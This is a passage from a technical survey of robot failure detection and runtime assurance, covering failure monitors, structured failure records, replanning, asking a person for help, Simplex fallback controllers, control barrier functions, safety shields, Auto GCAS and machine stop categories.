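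| FIPER, more sensitive threshold without a guarantee | 14 | 170 | 7% |

If the 500 runs fill an eight-hour shift, the monitor in the example alerts the operator every 13 minutes, usually with a false alarm. The operator may soon start pressing "resume" without looking, which would make the 12 true alarms useless too. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would miss more failures.

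A second check can filter the alarms before they reach the operator. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 11 true alarms and 2 false ones remain each day, so more than four in five are real. However, the system then misses roughly one more failure every two days. Since the second check runs only 36 times a day, it can be slow. There is time to run a vision-language model on an image, or to move the arm aside to give the camera a clear view.

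The second check has to use different evidence than the first, such as the weight on the tray, because a smear on the lens can cause errors in every model that uses the same camera. The arm also has to start its fallback at the first alarm and stay in it during the second check, so that the check doesn't delay the response to a real failure. The three failures that the first check missed never reach the second, so the software still has to measure the effects of each step after every run.

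### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm helps prevent harm only if enough time remains for the robot to react:

t(alarm) + t(reaction) < t(harm)

Each term is in seconds, with the alarm and the harm measured from the start of the run. The reaction includes the time the arm needs to stop or move away. If a casting slips out of the gripper 15 centimetres above the tray, it lands in about 0.17 seconds. In one of SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the object had slipped out, which at the bench would be too late to protect a hand below.

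The same alarm is still useful for recovery. It can stop the robot from trying to place a casting it no longer holds, or from fetching the next one while hot metal lies on the bench. The planner can then choose to try again, and the worker gets a warning.

It is hard to tell from published detection times which of these uses a monitor suits. With its more sensitive threshold, FIPER raised correct alarms on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. With the threshold designed to limit false alarms, the average was 47%. If the maximum were 30 seconds, the alarms would come after about 9 and 14 seconds, but neither number shows whether the casting was still in the gripper. In tests of SAFE, a person marked when each failed run needed intervention, and SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. In one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had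 hardly moved by then, so SAFE may have been detecting difficult starting scenes. Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms close to the start of the failure, which GPT-5.2 had labelled from video.

Steps that reduce false alarms can also add delay. Sentinel adds up its scores from the start of a run, and Römer and colleagues found that this detects many failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Adding up scores over a short window gives earlier warnings. VLA-FAIL smooths its chunk comparison so that each new reading counts for only a tenth of the score, so a sudden change can take several chunks to cross the threshold. *ReAP* (2026) instead proposes predicting risk from the action the robot is about to take.

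Even an early alarm may not warn of contact with a person, because these detectors are trained to predict whether the task will fail. If the robot brushes someone's hand and then puts the casting on the tray, the run counts as a success. Seligmann and colleagues warn that a robot working around people cannot rely on their monitor alone. The scanner and the safety-rated stop still have to protect the worker, whatever the failure score.

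The score can still make the work safer if the first response to a warning causes little delay. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either of FIPER's warnings where a failure could endanger people, despite the extra false alarms. In the casting cell, the software could slow the arm or switch to a simpler, verified controller after one warning, and call the operator only when both warnings agree. Slowing down shortens the arm's stopping distance if the warning is real and adds a few seconds if it is false.

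## Reporting failures and choosing the next attempt

After an alarm stops the arm, the planner or a person has to decide what to do next based on where the casting is. If it is still in the machine, the arm may only need to grasp it again, but a casting on the floor may be within reach of someone who hasn't noticed it.

### What a failure record contains

Besides the failed condition, the step and the evidence, a failure record should give the time, the suspected cause, the confidence in that cause, the present state, and the actions the robot may take next. Here is a record for a casting that slips out of the gripper on the way to the tray, with illustrative numbers:

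```
step:             4, carry to above the tray (attempt 1)
failed condition: casting held (invariant)
expected:         load 1.8 kg, jaws 42 mm apart
measured:         load 0.0 kg, jaws 0 mm apart
time:             14:32:07.3
suspected cause:  gripped by a thin edge, which slid out
  evidence:       jaws closed from 42 to 31 mm before the load fell;
                  no sideways force at the wrist
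  confidence:     medium, not confirmed
present state:
  arm:            stopped, 40 cm from the tray
  casting:        hot, position unknown
  tray:           empty (0 g)
  bench zone:     clear at 14:32:07.3
permitted next:   hold, take a picture, call the worker
```

The record lists measurements separately from the suspected cause. Software should copy the measured values directly from the sensors. A language model may suggest a cause, but it should not be able to change any other line, or its guess could end up in the plan as a fact. The permitted actions come from the step contract. Here they exclude arm movement, because the arm could push a hot casting whose position is no longer known.

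A confidence percentage would look more precise than "medium", but it's only useful if someone has checked that causes rated at 70% are right about seven times in ten. The times also matter, because a zone that was clear at 14:32 may be occupied at 14:33, so the earlier reading doesn't justify moving the arm.

### How a record changes the plan

A search planner needs the failure record written as facts. After the slip, the software deletes "gripper holds casting" from the planning problem, so no step that requires a held casting can start. If it also marks the casting's position as unknown, no plan can reach the goal until someone finds the casting.

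When a mobile robot's movement fails, *EvoPlan*'s software produces a short fact such as `route-blocked(route2)` or `no-safe-approach(robot1,human1)` and adds it to the next planning problem. Suppose a robot in region A has to reach region C, either directly by route 2 or by a longer way through region B.

1. The planner chooses route 2 because it is shorter.
2. On the way, a monitor detects a person too close to the route.
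3. The software reports route 2 as blocked, removes that connection from the problem and enters the robot's current position as the new start.
4. The planner searches again with the same goal. No action can use route 2 now, so the new plan goes through B.
5. A validator checks the new plan, and the robot switches to it.

Without the third step, the planner would have the same facts as before and could return the same plan. The added fact rules out the route only if the move action has "route not blocked" as a precondition or the software removes the connection.

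In four simulated runs of this kind, the robot replanned twice per run and covered all three target regions without a collision, although it once stopped 0.55 metres short of its final goal. A conventional search planner typically took a tenth of a second to produce each new plan. In two runs with a real robot searching an office for a backpack, a language model wrote the new plan, and the robot waited 18 seconds for it.

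That is too slow when someone steps in front of the robot, so EvoPlan also has a faster response. It marks the person as an obstacle on the robot's map and sends the navigation goal again, typically within 0.22 seconds. Even so, the measured distance to a person once fell to 2.5 centimetres, when the limit was one metre. There was no contact, but a replanning system that allows this still needs a separate protective stop.

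Records of blocked routes also need an expiry rule, or a robot could treat an aisle as blocked all day because one person walked through it. EvoPlan's software automatically removed 25 of its 28 obstacle marks once it was no longer tracking the person.

Some failures occur even when the plan has no error to correct. In ten simulated search missions, three failed even though every plan was valid, because the navigation software repeatedly aborted its attempts to reach a point. The failure record should therefore include navigation errors as well as planning facts.

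### Failure categories

A single failure record helps with the next attempt, and a few hundred that use the same categories can show an engineer what to repair. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested three VLAs and an older learned controller on tasks such as wiping a dish and unzipping a bag. They replayed the logs and videos of the failed trials and labelled each trial by its earliest causal error. If the gripper closed slightly to one side and the arm later drifted off course, they labelled the trial a grasp error.

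| Category | Typical case | Share of 180 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Gripper closes beside the object or at the wrong angle | 32% |
| Release or placement | Gripper opens too early or in the wrong place | 18% |
| Drift | Small errors build up during a long task | 15% |
| Instruction not followed | Robot wipes the dish when told to put the sponge in the pot | 10% |
| Perception | Model misjudges depth or position | 9% |
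| Timing | Planned and actual movement fall out of step | 6% |
| Language | Model misreads which object or relation is meant | 6% |

A further category, breakdown in unfamiliar conditions, has no separate figure, but the other shares leave about 4% for it.

Labelling a failure by its earliest error directs the repair to the right step. The casting fell during step 4, but if the gripper held it only by a thin edge, the error happened in step 2 and carrying it more slowly may not help. The software therefore has to keep the readings from earlier steps, including steps that passed their checks.

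The categories overlap, however. The first four describe what went wrong in the task and the others describe a fault in the model, so a grasp that missed because of a depth error could go under "grasp" or "perception". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their cases are hard to trace to a single cause. A practical rule for a factory is to separate failures that need different responses. For example, a casting that never left the machine and one that fell on the bench should be in different categories, even if both began with a poor grasp.

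### Models trained to name failures

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) was an early system for explaining robot failures with a language model. It summarised what the robot had sensed at each subgoal, and the language model used the summary to check for failures and explain them. Later projects trained vision-language models on large sets of failures, most of which they created artificially.

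*Guardian* uses more than 36,000 examples. In simulation, its developers altered successful runs so that, for instance, the gripper failed to close. For real recordings, they either changed the instruction but not the video, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. The model checks a plan before the robot starts and each subtask after it ends, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

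In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the type of failure and output a corrective movement. They pushed a simulated arm off course and kept a correction in the training data only if replaying the attempt with that correction completed the task. The resulting model takes control from a vision-language-action (VLA) model every ten steps, corrects the arm if it detects a problem, and hands control back.

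| Model | Training data | Output | Accuracy | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | 36,000 examples, simulated and real | Verdict with written reasoning | 77–86% on subtasks and 70–89% on plans, in real-world tests | From 45% to 54% in simulation |
| *FailSafe* | 131,000 failures with corrections and 56,000 successes, all simulated | Failure type and corrective movement | 91% for detection, 84% for type, in simulation | Up 4.0 to 22.6 percentage points in simulation |
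| I-FailSense | Successful recordings, half of them paired with a wrong instruction | Verdict only | About 90% in simulation, 74% on real recordings | Not tested |

How much FailSafe helps depends on how well the VLA performed without it. The weakest, OpenVLA, went from about 11 successes in 75 runs to 28, while π0-FAST went from 59 to 62. All three tasks involved picking up, pushing or stacking cubes, and the method does not yet correct errors such as choosing the wrong object.

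Guardian also ran on a real arm that packed food, arranged fruit and stacked cups, with up to three retries. Across the three tasks, the arm succeeded in 34 of 60 normal runs without a checker and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, Guardian raised successes from 9 to 38 of 60. With the same underlying model as the checker but without the failure training, the arm succeeded in 25 of the 60 disturbed runs but only 28 of the 60 normal ones, so a checker that is often wrong can make an undisturbed robot worse.

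Accuracy can also fall sharply on another team's data. Guardian's developers tested the released version of I-FailSense on three sets of real-world recordings, and it judged 43% to 53% of subtasks correctly, about the same as guessing. One set was their own, but the results were similar on the other two.

### Whether the explanation is the true cause

A model can detect a failure without identifying the cause. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o distinguished failed from successful runs 70% of the time but named the right type of failure in only 20% of cases. Guardian's published accuracy measures only its verdicts, so a right verdict with a wrong explanation still counts as correct. Another model, which had been given the answer, wrote the explanations Guardian learned from.

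Guardian's effect on task success also doesn't show whether its explanations help the robot choose its next attempt. Its developers compared it with a version that had the same failure training but wrote no reasoning. On the real arm, the reasoning added 3 successes in 60 normal runs and 5 in 60 disturbed ones, and in simulation it raised average success from 51% to 54%. Most of the benefit on the real arm therefore came from noticing the failure and trying again. The team did not test correct verdicts with deliberately wrong explanations, so the gain from reasoning could have come from better verdicts or from better replanning.

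A stronger test is to remove the suspected cause and repeat the attempt. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) does this with two simulated arms at a locked door. One arm turns a key and the other pushes, and the door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned. The force threshold differs for each attempt, and no sensor reports it. In 119 of the 758 attempts, the arms acted at different times and the push was also too weak. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of these 119 attempts, lowering the threshold alone opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all of them.

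The causes a program could identify depended on where its sensors were. The force sensor on the pushing hand could not reveal that the key had turned late, because its readings were the same as in an attempt that needed more force. If the program chose a repair from that sensor alone, the robot would push harder for no reason. When the key hand was late, no sensor could show whether the push had also been too weak, so an accurate record would list that second cause as "undecided".

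Bonin and colleagues also showed the same pictures to a vision-language model and asked "was this hand late?" in three wordings. They measured how often it ranked a late attempt above one that had failed for lack of force, where guessing gives 50%. Depending on the wording, the result ranged from 47% to 98% for the key hand and from 37% to 97% for the pushing hand. A fluent answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence of the cause. Engineers should test several wordings on failures with known causes, and give more weight to a sensor that measures the suspected cause directly.

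The uncertainty matters less if the next attempt allows for it. The team repeated 386 blocked attempts with up to two tries each:

| Method | Repaired at first try | Repaired within two tries | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause and correct it | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Correct the likely cause, then both | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Know the true cause | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Correct everything at once | 297 | 297 | 386 |

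Correcting both causes on the second try repaired as many failed attempts as knowing the true cause, though it often needed that extra try. Correcting everything at once was quickest but used a harder push every time. A harder push may be acceptable for a simulated door, but at the casting bench the resistance could come from somebody's hand. A retry there must stay within the step's force limit, whatever the suspected cause.

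These results come from scripted movements with regular delays. When the arms started at random times, their recorded positions no longer reliably showed which arm was late.

### Explanations for people

The worker who reads the record needs an explanation that helps them decide what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, gave non-experts different explanations of a household robot's failed pick-and-place tasks. People were best at identifying the failure and how to fix it when the explanation included the context and the robot's previous actions. "Could not grasp the cup" is less useful than "found the cup, moved to it, and could not grasp it because another object is in the way".

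In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people fill a shelf with a robot that sometimes failed. Whether people resolved a failure depended on both its type and how much the robot explained, so more text will not help with every fault. Neither study involved trained operators repairing an industrial robot, so a factory should time its own workers on staged faults before choosing a format.

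At the casting bench, the display could read: "The casting dropped on the way to the tray. It is hot and its location is unknown. The arm has stopped. Find the casting before you restart." The jaw widths and forces can stay in the full record for the engineer.

### Retry, replan, ask or hold

The software can choose its response by taking the first of these rules that applies:

1. **Hold** if a person may be exposed to the hazard, or if the robot has lost track of a dangerous object. Warn people nearby and call someone.
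2. **Ask a person** if the next action is irreversible and a precondition is still undecided after measuring, if the instruction has several plausible meanings, or if the robot has used up its retries.
3. **Replan** if the current plan can no longer work but another could. For example, if the tray is full, the robot can use a second one.
4. **Retry** if the failure did no harm, new measurements confirm the preconditions, and something about the attempt will be different, such as the grasp point.

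If none of the options applies, the robot holds and asks what to do. It keeps holding until it gets an answer, and silence never counts as permission. How to hold safely depends on the machine, for example whether it is an arm or a drone.

The first rule applies to the slipped casting, even though a retry might seem natural. If the jaws had closed on nothing while the casting was still in the machine, the fourth rule would allow another grasp after the arm had backed out and taken a new picture.

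Retries need a limit because each failure makes a lasting fault more likely. Suppose 80% of failed grasps have a passing cause, so that a retry works nine times in ten, and the other 20% have a lasting cause that no retry can overcome. The chance that a retry works is then:

- first retry: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%
- second retry: 0.08 × 0.9 / 0.28 ≈ 26%
- third retry: 0.008 × 0.9 / 0.208 ≈ 3%

Each denominator is the share of failures still unresolved before that retry. With these numbers, one retry is clearly worthwhile, a second is reasonable only if it is quick and harmless, and a third mostly delays the call for help. An engineer can replace the assumed shares with counts from the failure records.

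The software should count attempts for each object and step, and the planner should not be able to change that count. Otherwise, a planner that writes a new plan after each failure could restart the count each time and attempt the same grasp indefinitely.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

The rule about ambiguous instructions needs a way to measure ambiguity. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which turns the choice of the next step into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes several actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. The software discards every option below a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

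Suppose the worker tells the cobot to "put this one with the others". The model assigns a probability of 48% to the cooling tray, 39% to the trimming end, 9% to the scrap bin and 4% to something else. Only the tray and the trimming end are above the 15% threshold, so the cobot asks the worker which one they meant. If the tray had received 90%, the cobot would have gone ahead without asking.

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal calibration on example tasks with known answers. If the engineer allows a 10% error rate, the right option stays on the list in at least 90% of new cases on average, as long as they resemble the examples. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the person answers correctly and the robot's skills work. SafeGate instead defers before a task is accepted, based on hazards and missing information.

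Later methods are designed to reduce unnecessary questions. *LAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) combines the model's probabilities with a score for whether each action is possible and safe in the scene, so that an impossible option doesn't trigger a question. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model reason about the ambiguity using similar worked examples before it rates the options.

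A clear instruction can still be dangerous to carry out. A model may be 95% sure that the worker wants the hot casting at the trimming end, in which case a robot using KnowNo would proceed without asking. The step contract must still block the action until the temperature probe confirms that the casting has cooled. The same check must apply if the robot asks and the worker, in a hurry, chooses the trimming end.

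## Handing control to a simpler controller

Something has to control the robot while the planner writes a new plan or a worker answers a question. Runtime assurance uses a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance. A learned skill that is going wrong keeps sending commands until something overrides it, so the simple controller also has to take over early enough to prevent harm.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit it to Lui Sha, one of their co-authors, who described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

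- The high-performance controller does the work. It can be a VLA or any other software, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify. Often it only brakes or holds a position.
- The monitor disconnects the high-performance controller while the safe controller can still bring the robot to a safe state.

The safety proof covers the monitor, the safe controller and the switch between them. A factory can therefore install a new VLA without repeating the proof, as long as the robot, its tools and its surroundings still match the proof's assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models, but it is a research agenda and doesn't test one.

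### Switching before the danger

Suppose a mobile robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards someone who is standing still. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows by 2 m/s². In the worst case, the robot crosses the boundary just after a check, so it drives on at full speed for 0.3 seconds before it starts to brake:

1.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.45 + 0.5625 ≈ 1.01 m

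A check may let the robot continue only if it has at least this much room. If the engineer set the boundary at half a metre, the robot could have 5 centimetres left when the brakes engage, and it would then hit the person at about 1.43 m/s.

Driving more slowly helps far more than checking more often. At half the speed, the robot needs 0.37 metres to stop. Running the monitor ten times as often shortens the stopping distance by 0.135 metres. Safety standards require robots to keep more than the stopping distance away from people, because people also move.

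### Reachable sets

The sum above uses one exact speed and one exact braking rate. A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in after a given time, including the effects of measurement errors and worn brakes. If the true speed could be 1.55 m/s and the brakes might manage only 1.8 m/s², the required distance grows to

1.55 × 0.3 + 1.55² / (2 × 1.8) ≈ 1.13 m

When an arm is near a person, the software calculates the space that each link and each part of the person's body could occupy, and switches to the simpler controller before the arm's space and the person's can overlap. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that such calculations can need too much memory and processing for a real-time computer, especially when the system has many variables.

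Some of the work can happen in advance. Nesti and colleagues tested a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. They first calculated a region from which the safe controller can bring the pendulum back to balance:

xᵀPx < 1

Here x contains the pendulum's two angles and their speeds, and P is a fixed matrix that describes the shape of the region. While the pendulum runs, the monitor calculates only this one number, which takes less than half a microsecond. In one trial, the neural network was losing control after a strong push, so the monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the pendulum's balance.

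The monitor checked only the current state, so a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because the region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function changes a command gradually instead of switching controllers. The engineer defines a quantity h that is zero at the safety boundary and positive inside it. Every command must then satisfy

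dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. In words, h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If a command breaks the inequality, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose the arm must stay 0.3 metres from a hand. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.3. While the hand is still, h falls at the arm's approach speed v, so with α = 1 per second the rule becomes

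v ≤ d − 0.3

At a distance of 0.8 metres, the filter leaves a command to approach at 0.25 m/s unchanged. At 0.45 metres, it reduces the speed to 0.15 m/s, and at 0.3 metres it prevents the arm from getting any closer. The arm can still move sideways or away, so it can continue some of its work.

This simple version assumes that the arm reaches the commanded speed immediately. For a heavy robot, h also has to account for the braking distance. The arm must also be able to satisfy the rule at all times. If a hand 0.4 metres away approaches at 1 m/s, the arm would have to retreat at 0.9 m/s. An arm limited to 0.25 m/s can't do that, so the designer has to make it start slowing earlier, based on how fast a hand can move.

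### A checked stop before every movement

Another approach is to let the robot move only if it already has a safe way to stop afterwards. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff developed such a safety shield for robot arms near people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the procedure, which the shield repeats throughout the task:

1. Take the next short piece of the intended movement.
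2. Add a failsafe trajectory, which leads from the end of that piece to a state that stays safe, such as a standstill.
3. Calculate the space that the arm and the person could occupy during both parts.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, carry out the intended piece. Otherwise, follow the failsafe trajectory from the last check that passed.

The arm begins with a checked stop available, and it starts each new piece of movement only when it has another checked stop. This guarantees that it always has a checked stop available, whatever movement the learned controller proposes.

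According to the same paper, the shield restricts the arm less if it runs more often than the learned controller chooses an action. An illustrative calculation shows why. Assume that the arm brakes at 1 m/s², a hand can move at up to 2 m/s, and the sensors have no delay:

| Arm speed | Length of the intended piece | Distance needed between arm and hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.66 m |
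| 0.25 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.64 m |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.31 m |

The hand's movement accounts for most of each distance, because the hand can travel 1.5 metres while the first arm finishes its piece and stops. A shield that checked the full half second would rarely let the arm move at a shared bench.

Even with frequent checks, a learned controller may keep proposing movements that the shield has to interrupt. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes software that corrects a proposed action before a failsafe stop becomes necessary. The software either replaces the action with a safe one or projects it, which means changing it just enough to make it safe. The paper reports significantly fewer failsafe interventions in simulated navigation tasks and a human-robot collaboration task. It also demonstrates the method on a real six-joint arm in a human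 environment.

### Tests on a wheeled robot

Nesti and colleagues also tested Simplex on a small rover, the AgileX Scout Mini, in a 20-metre corridor with two turns. A neural network steered, and the monitor used distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. The network and the safety software ran in isolated virtual machines on one board, so a fault or intrusion on the network's side could not disable the monitor.

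When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack, the team doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safe controller reduced these commands near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

These were demonstrations, without enough repeated runs to estimate a failure rate. Protection was also weaker at the sides than at the front because the team made the side zones smaller. The corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The team considered this safe because the network's output normally can't exceed 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

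*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) used the same model of rover for inspections at nuclear sites. The safety system's only rule is that the robot must stop if the LiDAR detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A small decision program applies the rule, and a second program replaces the navigation software's speed commands with zero.

The team used a model checker to prove this property of the decision program:

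G (too_close → F stopped)

Whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it will eventually record that the robot has stopped. The second program was also modelled in Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking. Proofs on this model show that a stop request always produces a zero-speed command and that other commands pass through unchanged.

These proofs don't show that the robot stops in time. The property uses "eventually" because the model checker can't express deadlines. The decision program also adds the belief "stopped" after sending the stop signal, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. This is the same mistake as marking a gripper "open" because the software sent the command. With the delays and braking rate from the earlier example, a 5-centimetre boundary is enough only at speeds up to about 0.15 m/s.

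In simulation, the rule stopped the robot so often that the team changed the navigation settings to keep its paths away from obstacles, but the rule still triggered several times. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which people moved during the run, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. Benjumea and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran. They point out that stopping near a hazard may leave the robot in an unsafe place.

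### Auto GCAS

Military aviation has a much longer record of use. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an undamaged fighter aircraft into the ground. The pilot has the role of the unverified controller, and may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

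Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a fallback system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the system. It waits until the last instant to act so the pilot can fly low on purpose.

Tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither count has a date, so the current total may be higher. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May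 2026, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The Navy plans to install it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This is good evidence that a simple fallback can save lives when an unreliable controller fails. However, a count of saves doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. The task is also easier in some ways than protecting a worker's hand at a workbench, because mountains don't move, so engineers can map them in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to approaching ground.

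### Handing control back

The braking sum is zero when the robot is standing still. A monitor that used only that sum would return control as soon as the robot stopped, and the robot could keep starting and stopping, like the arm that bobs up and down when a hand hovers at the edge of the scanned zone.

The usual solution is hysteresis, meaning a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. In the pendulum experiment, the safe controller takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1, and the neural network regains control only when it falls below 0.1. According to Asia Times, Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

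The safe controller must also be able to bring the robot to a state where it can return control. The pendulum's safe controller can do this because it restores balance. A controller that only brakes will leave a robot in front of a wall indefinitely. Safe-ROS has this problem because it blocks all movement commands, even a command to reverse, while an obstacle is too close. An engineer could allow slow movement away from the obstacle if a sensor confirms that the space behind the robot is clear, or require a person to take over.

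Before the planner resumes, the software should discard any movements it calculated before the switch. Repeated switches need a limit, just as retries do.

### If the monitor and the planner share a sensor

Simplex protects against bad decisions, but a wrong sensor reading can mislead both controllers and the monitor. The Safe-ROS robot and the rover in the corridor each use one LiDAR for both navigation and the stop rule. If the LiDAR misses a glass door, the planner may steer the robot towards it and the monitor will not intervene.

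Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss a hand in 1% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.01% of cases. But if half of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as a dirty lens, both miss it in at least 0.5% of cases, fifty times as often.

Benjumea and colleagues intend a final version of Safe-ROS to have separate computers and redundant sensors. As with the second check on an alarm, a different kind of sensor is better than another copy of the same one. The monitor should also switch to the simpler controller when readings are missing or outdated. In the pendulum experiment, the monitor checks that the neural network's output is fresh, and the same test can apply to sensor data. These measures don't help if no sensor can detect the hazard.

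### If the boundary is too cautious

A monitor that assumes the worst about every object may stop the robot so often that the robot does little useful work, and operators may then bypass the monitor. Slower movement and more frequent checks reduce the distance the robot must keep from objects, and better information about those objects can reduce it further.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with simulated cars. They started from Perception Simplex, which has a LiDAR-based safety layer proven to detect obstacles of a certain height up to a known distance. If the learned driving system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But it has no information about traffic lanes, so it also stops for obstacles beside the road.

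Synergistic Simplex allows the safety layer to use the lane markings that the learned system has detected. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The team repeated each test ten times, with the learned system made to miss the obstacle:

| System | Collisions per run, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed routes |
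|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driving alone | 1.0 | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 70% | 15.1 s |

Neither safety design completed a route with an obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planner before the car had to brake. The planner steered around the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

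Letting a safety layer use the output of a learned model can undermine its guarantee. Bansal and colleagues therefore allow it only if that output does not feed into the detector that the safety layer is checking, or depend on it. Obstacle detection can then fail without causing a collision, provided that the lane detection is correct. If both fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex:

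f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ instead of f₁

Here f₁ is the chance that the lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ is the chance that an unprotected missed obstacle causes one, and f₃ is the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 56%. Without a safety layer, the car's risk would be 92%.

The proof also assumes that all sensors work and that no obstacle is moving towards the car, so it would not cover a worker reaching across the bench. The results do support sending the monitor's constraints back to the planner, because the safety layer still checks every new action before the robot carries it out.

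### A collision filter has no data on temperature

A collision filter works with positions and speeds, so it can approve a movement that is dangerous for another reason. For example, it could let a service robot carry a cup of hot coffee to a child, as long as the robot touches no one on the way. The safe controller can also cause harm if it brakes suddenly. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the coffee by about 12 degrees, which raises it by roughly 8 millimetres at the edge of an 8-centimetre-wide cup, enough to spill a full cup even without sloshing.

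Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty instructions to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use too much of their fuel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these errors, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same share as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission would remain possible raised this to 73% and roughly halved the violations of restricted areas. Tsai and Hariri wrote the mission rules into that monitor, so it could detect only the kinds of error they had anticipated.

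The step contract for the cup has to add a temperature limit, like the cooled-casting rule at the bench, and a speed limit low enough for the robot to brake without spilling. Thumm and Althoff's shield would also need changes in the casting cell, because the hot metal is still unsafe to touch after the arm stops. The failsafe trajectory has to end with the casting out of the worker's reach, and the shield has to check the space around the hot metal as well as the arm.

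## Safe fallbacks for factory arms and humanoids

A factory arm's usual fallback is to stop. An arm on a fixed base won't fall over, and its brakes can hold it in position until someone arrives. But the wrong kind of stop can drop a casting or keep a trapped hand pinned. A humanoid that loses power falls over.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power:

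| Category | What happens | When it is right | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes stop the arm | The controller has failed or no longer responds | The arm can leave its path while the brakes engage |
| 1 | The controller slows the arm, then power goes off | A fast or heavy arm has to stop and stay off | The controller must work until the arm stands still |
| 2 | The controller slows the arm and holds it still with power on | Work will resume soon, as at a shared bench | A fault could move the arm again |

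A heavy arm may travel further if the power is cut at once, leaving only the brakes to stop it, than if its motors slow it down. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the arm to a halt, then cuts the power. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a set time even if the arm is still moving.

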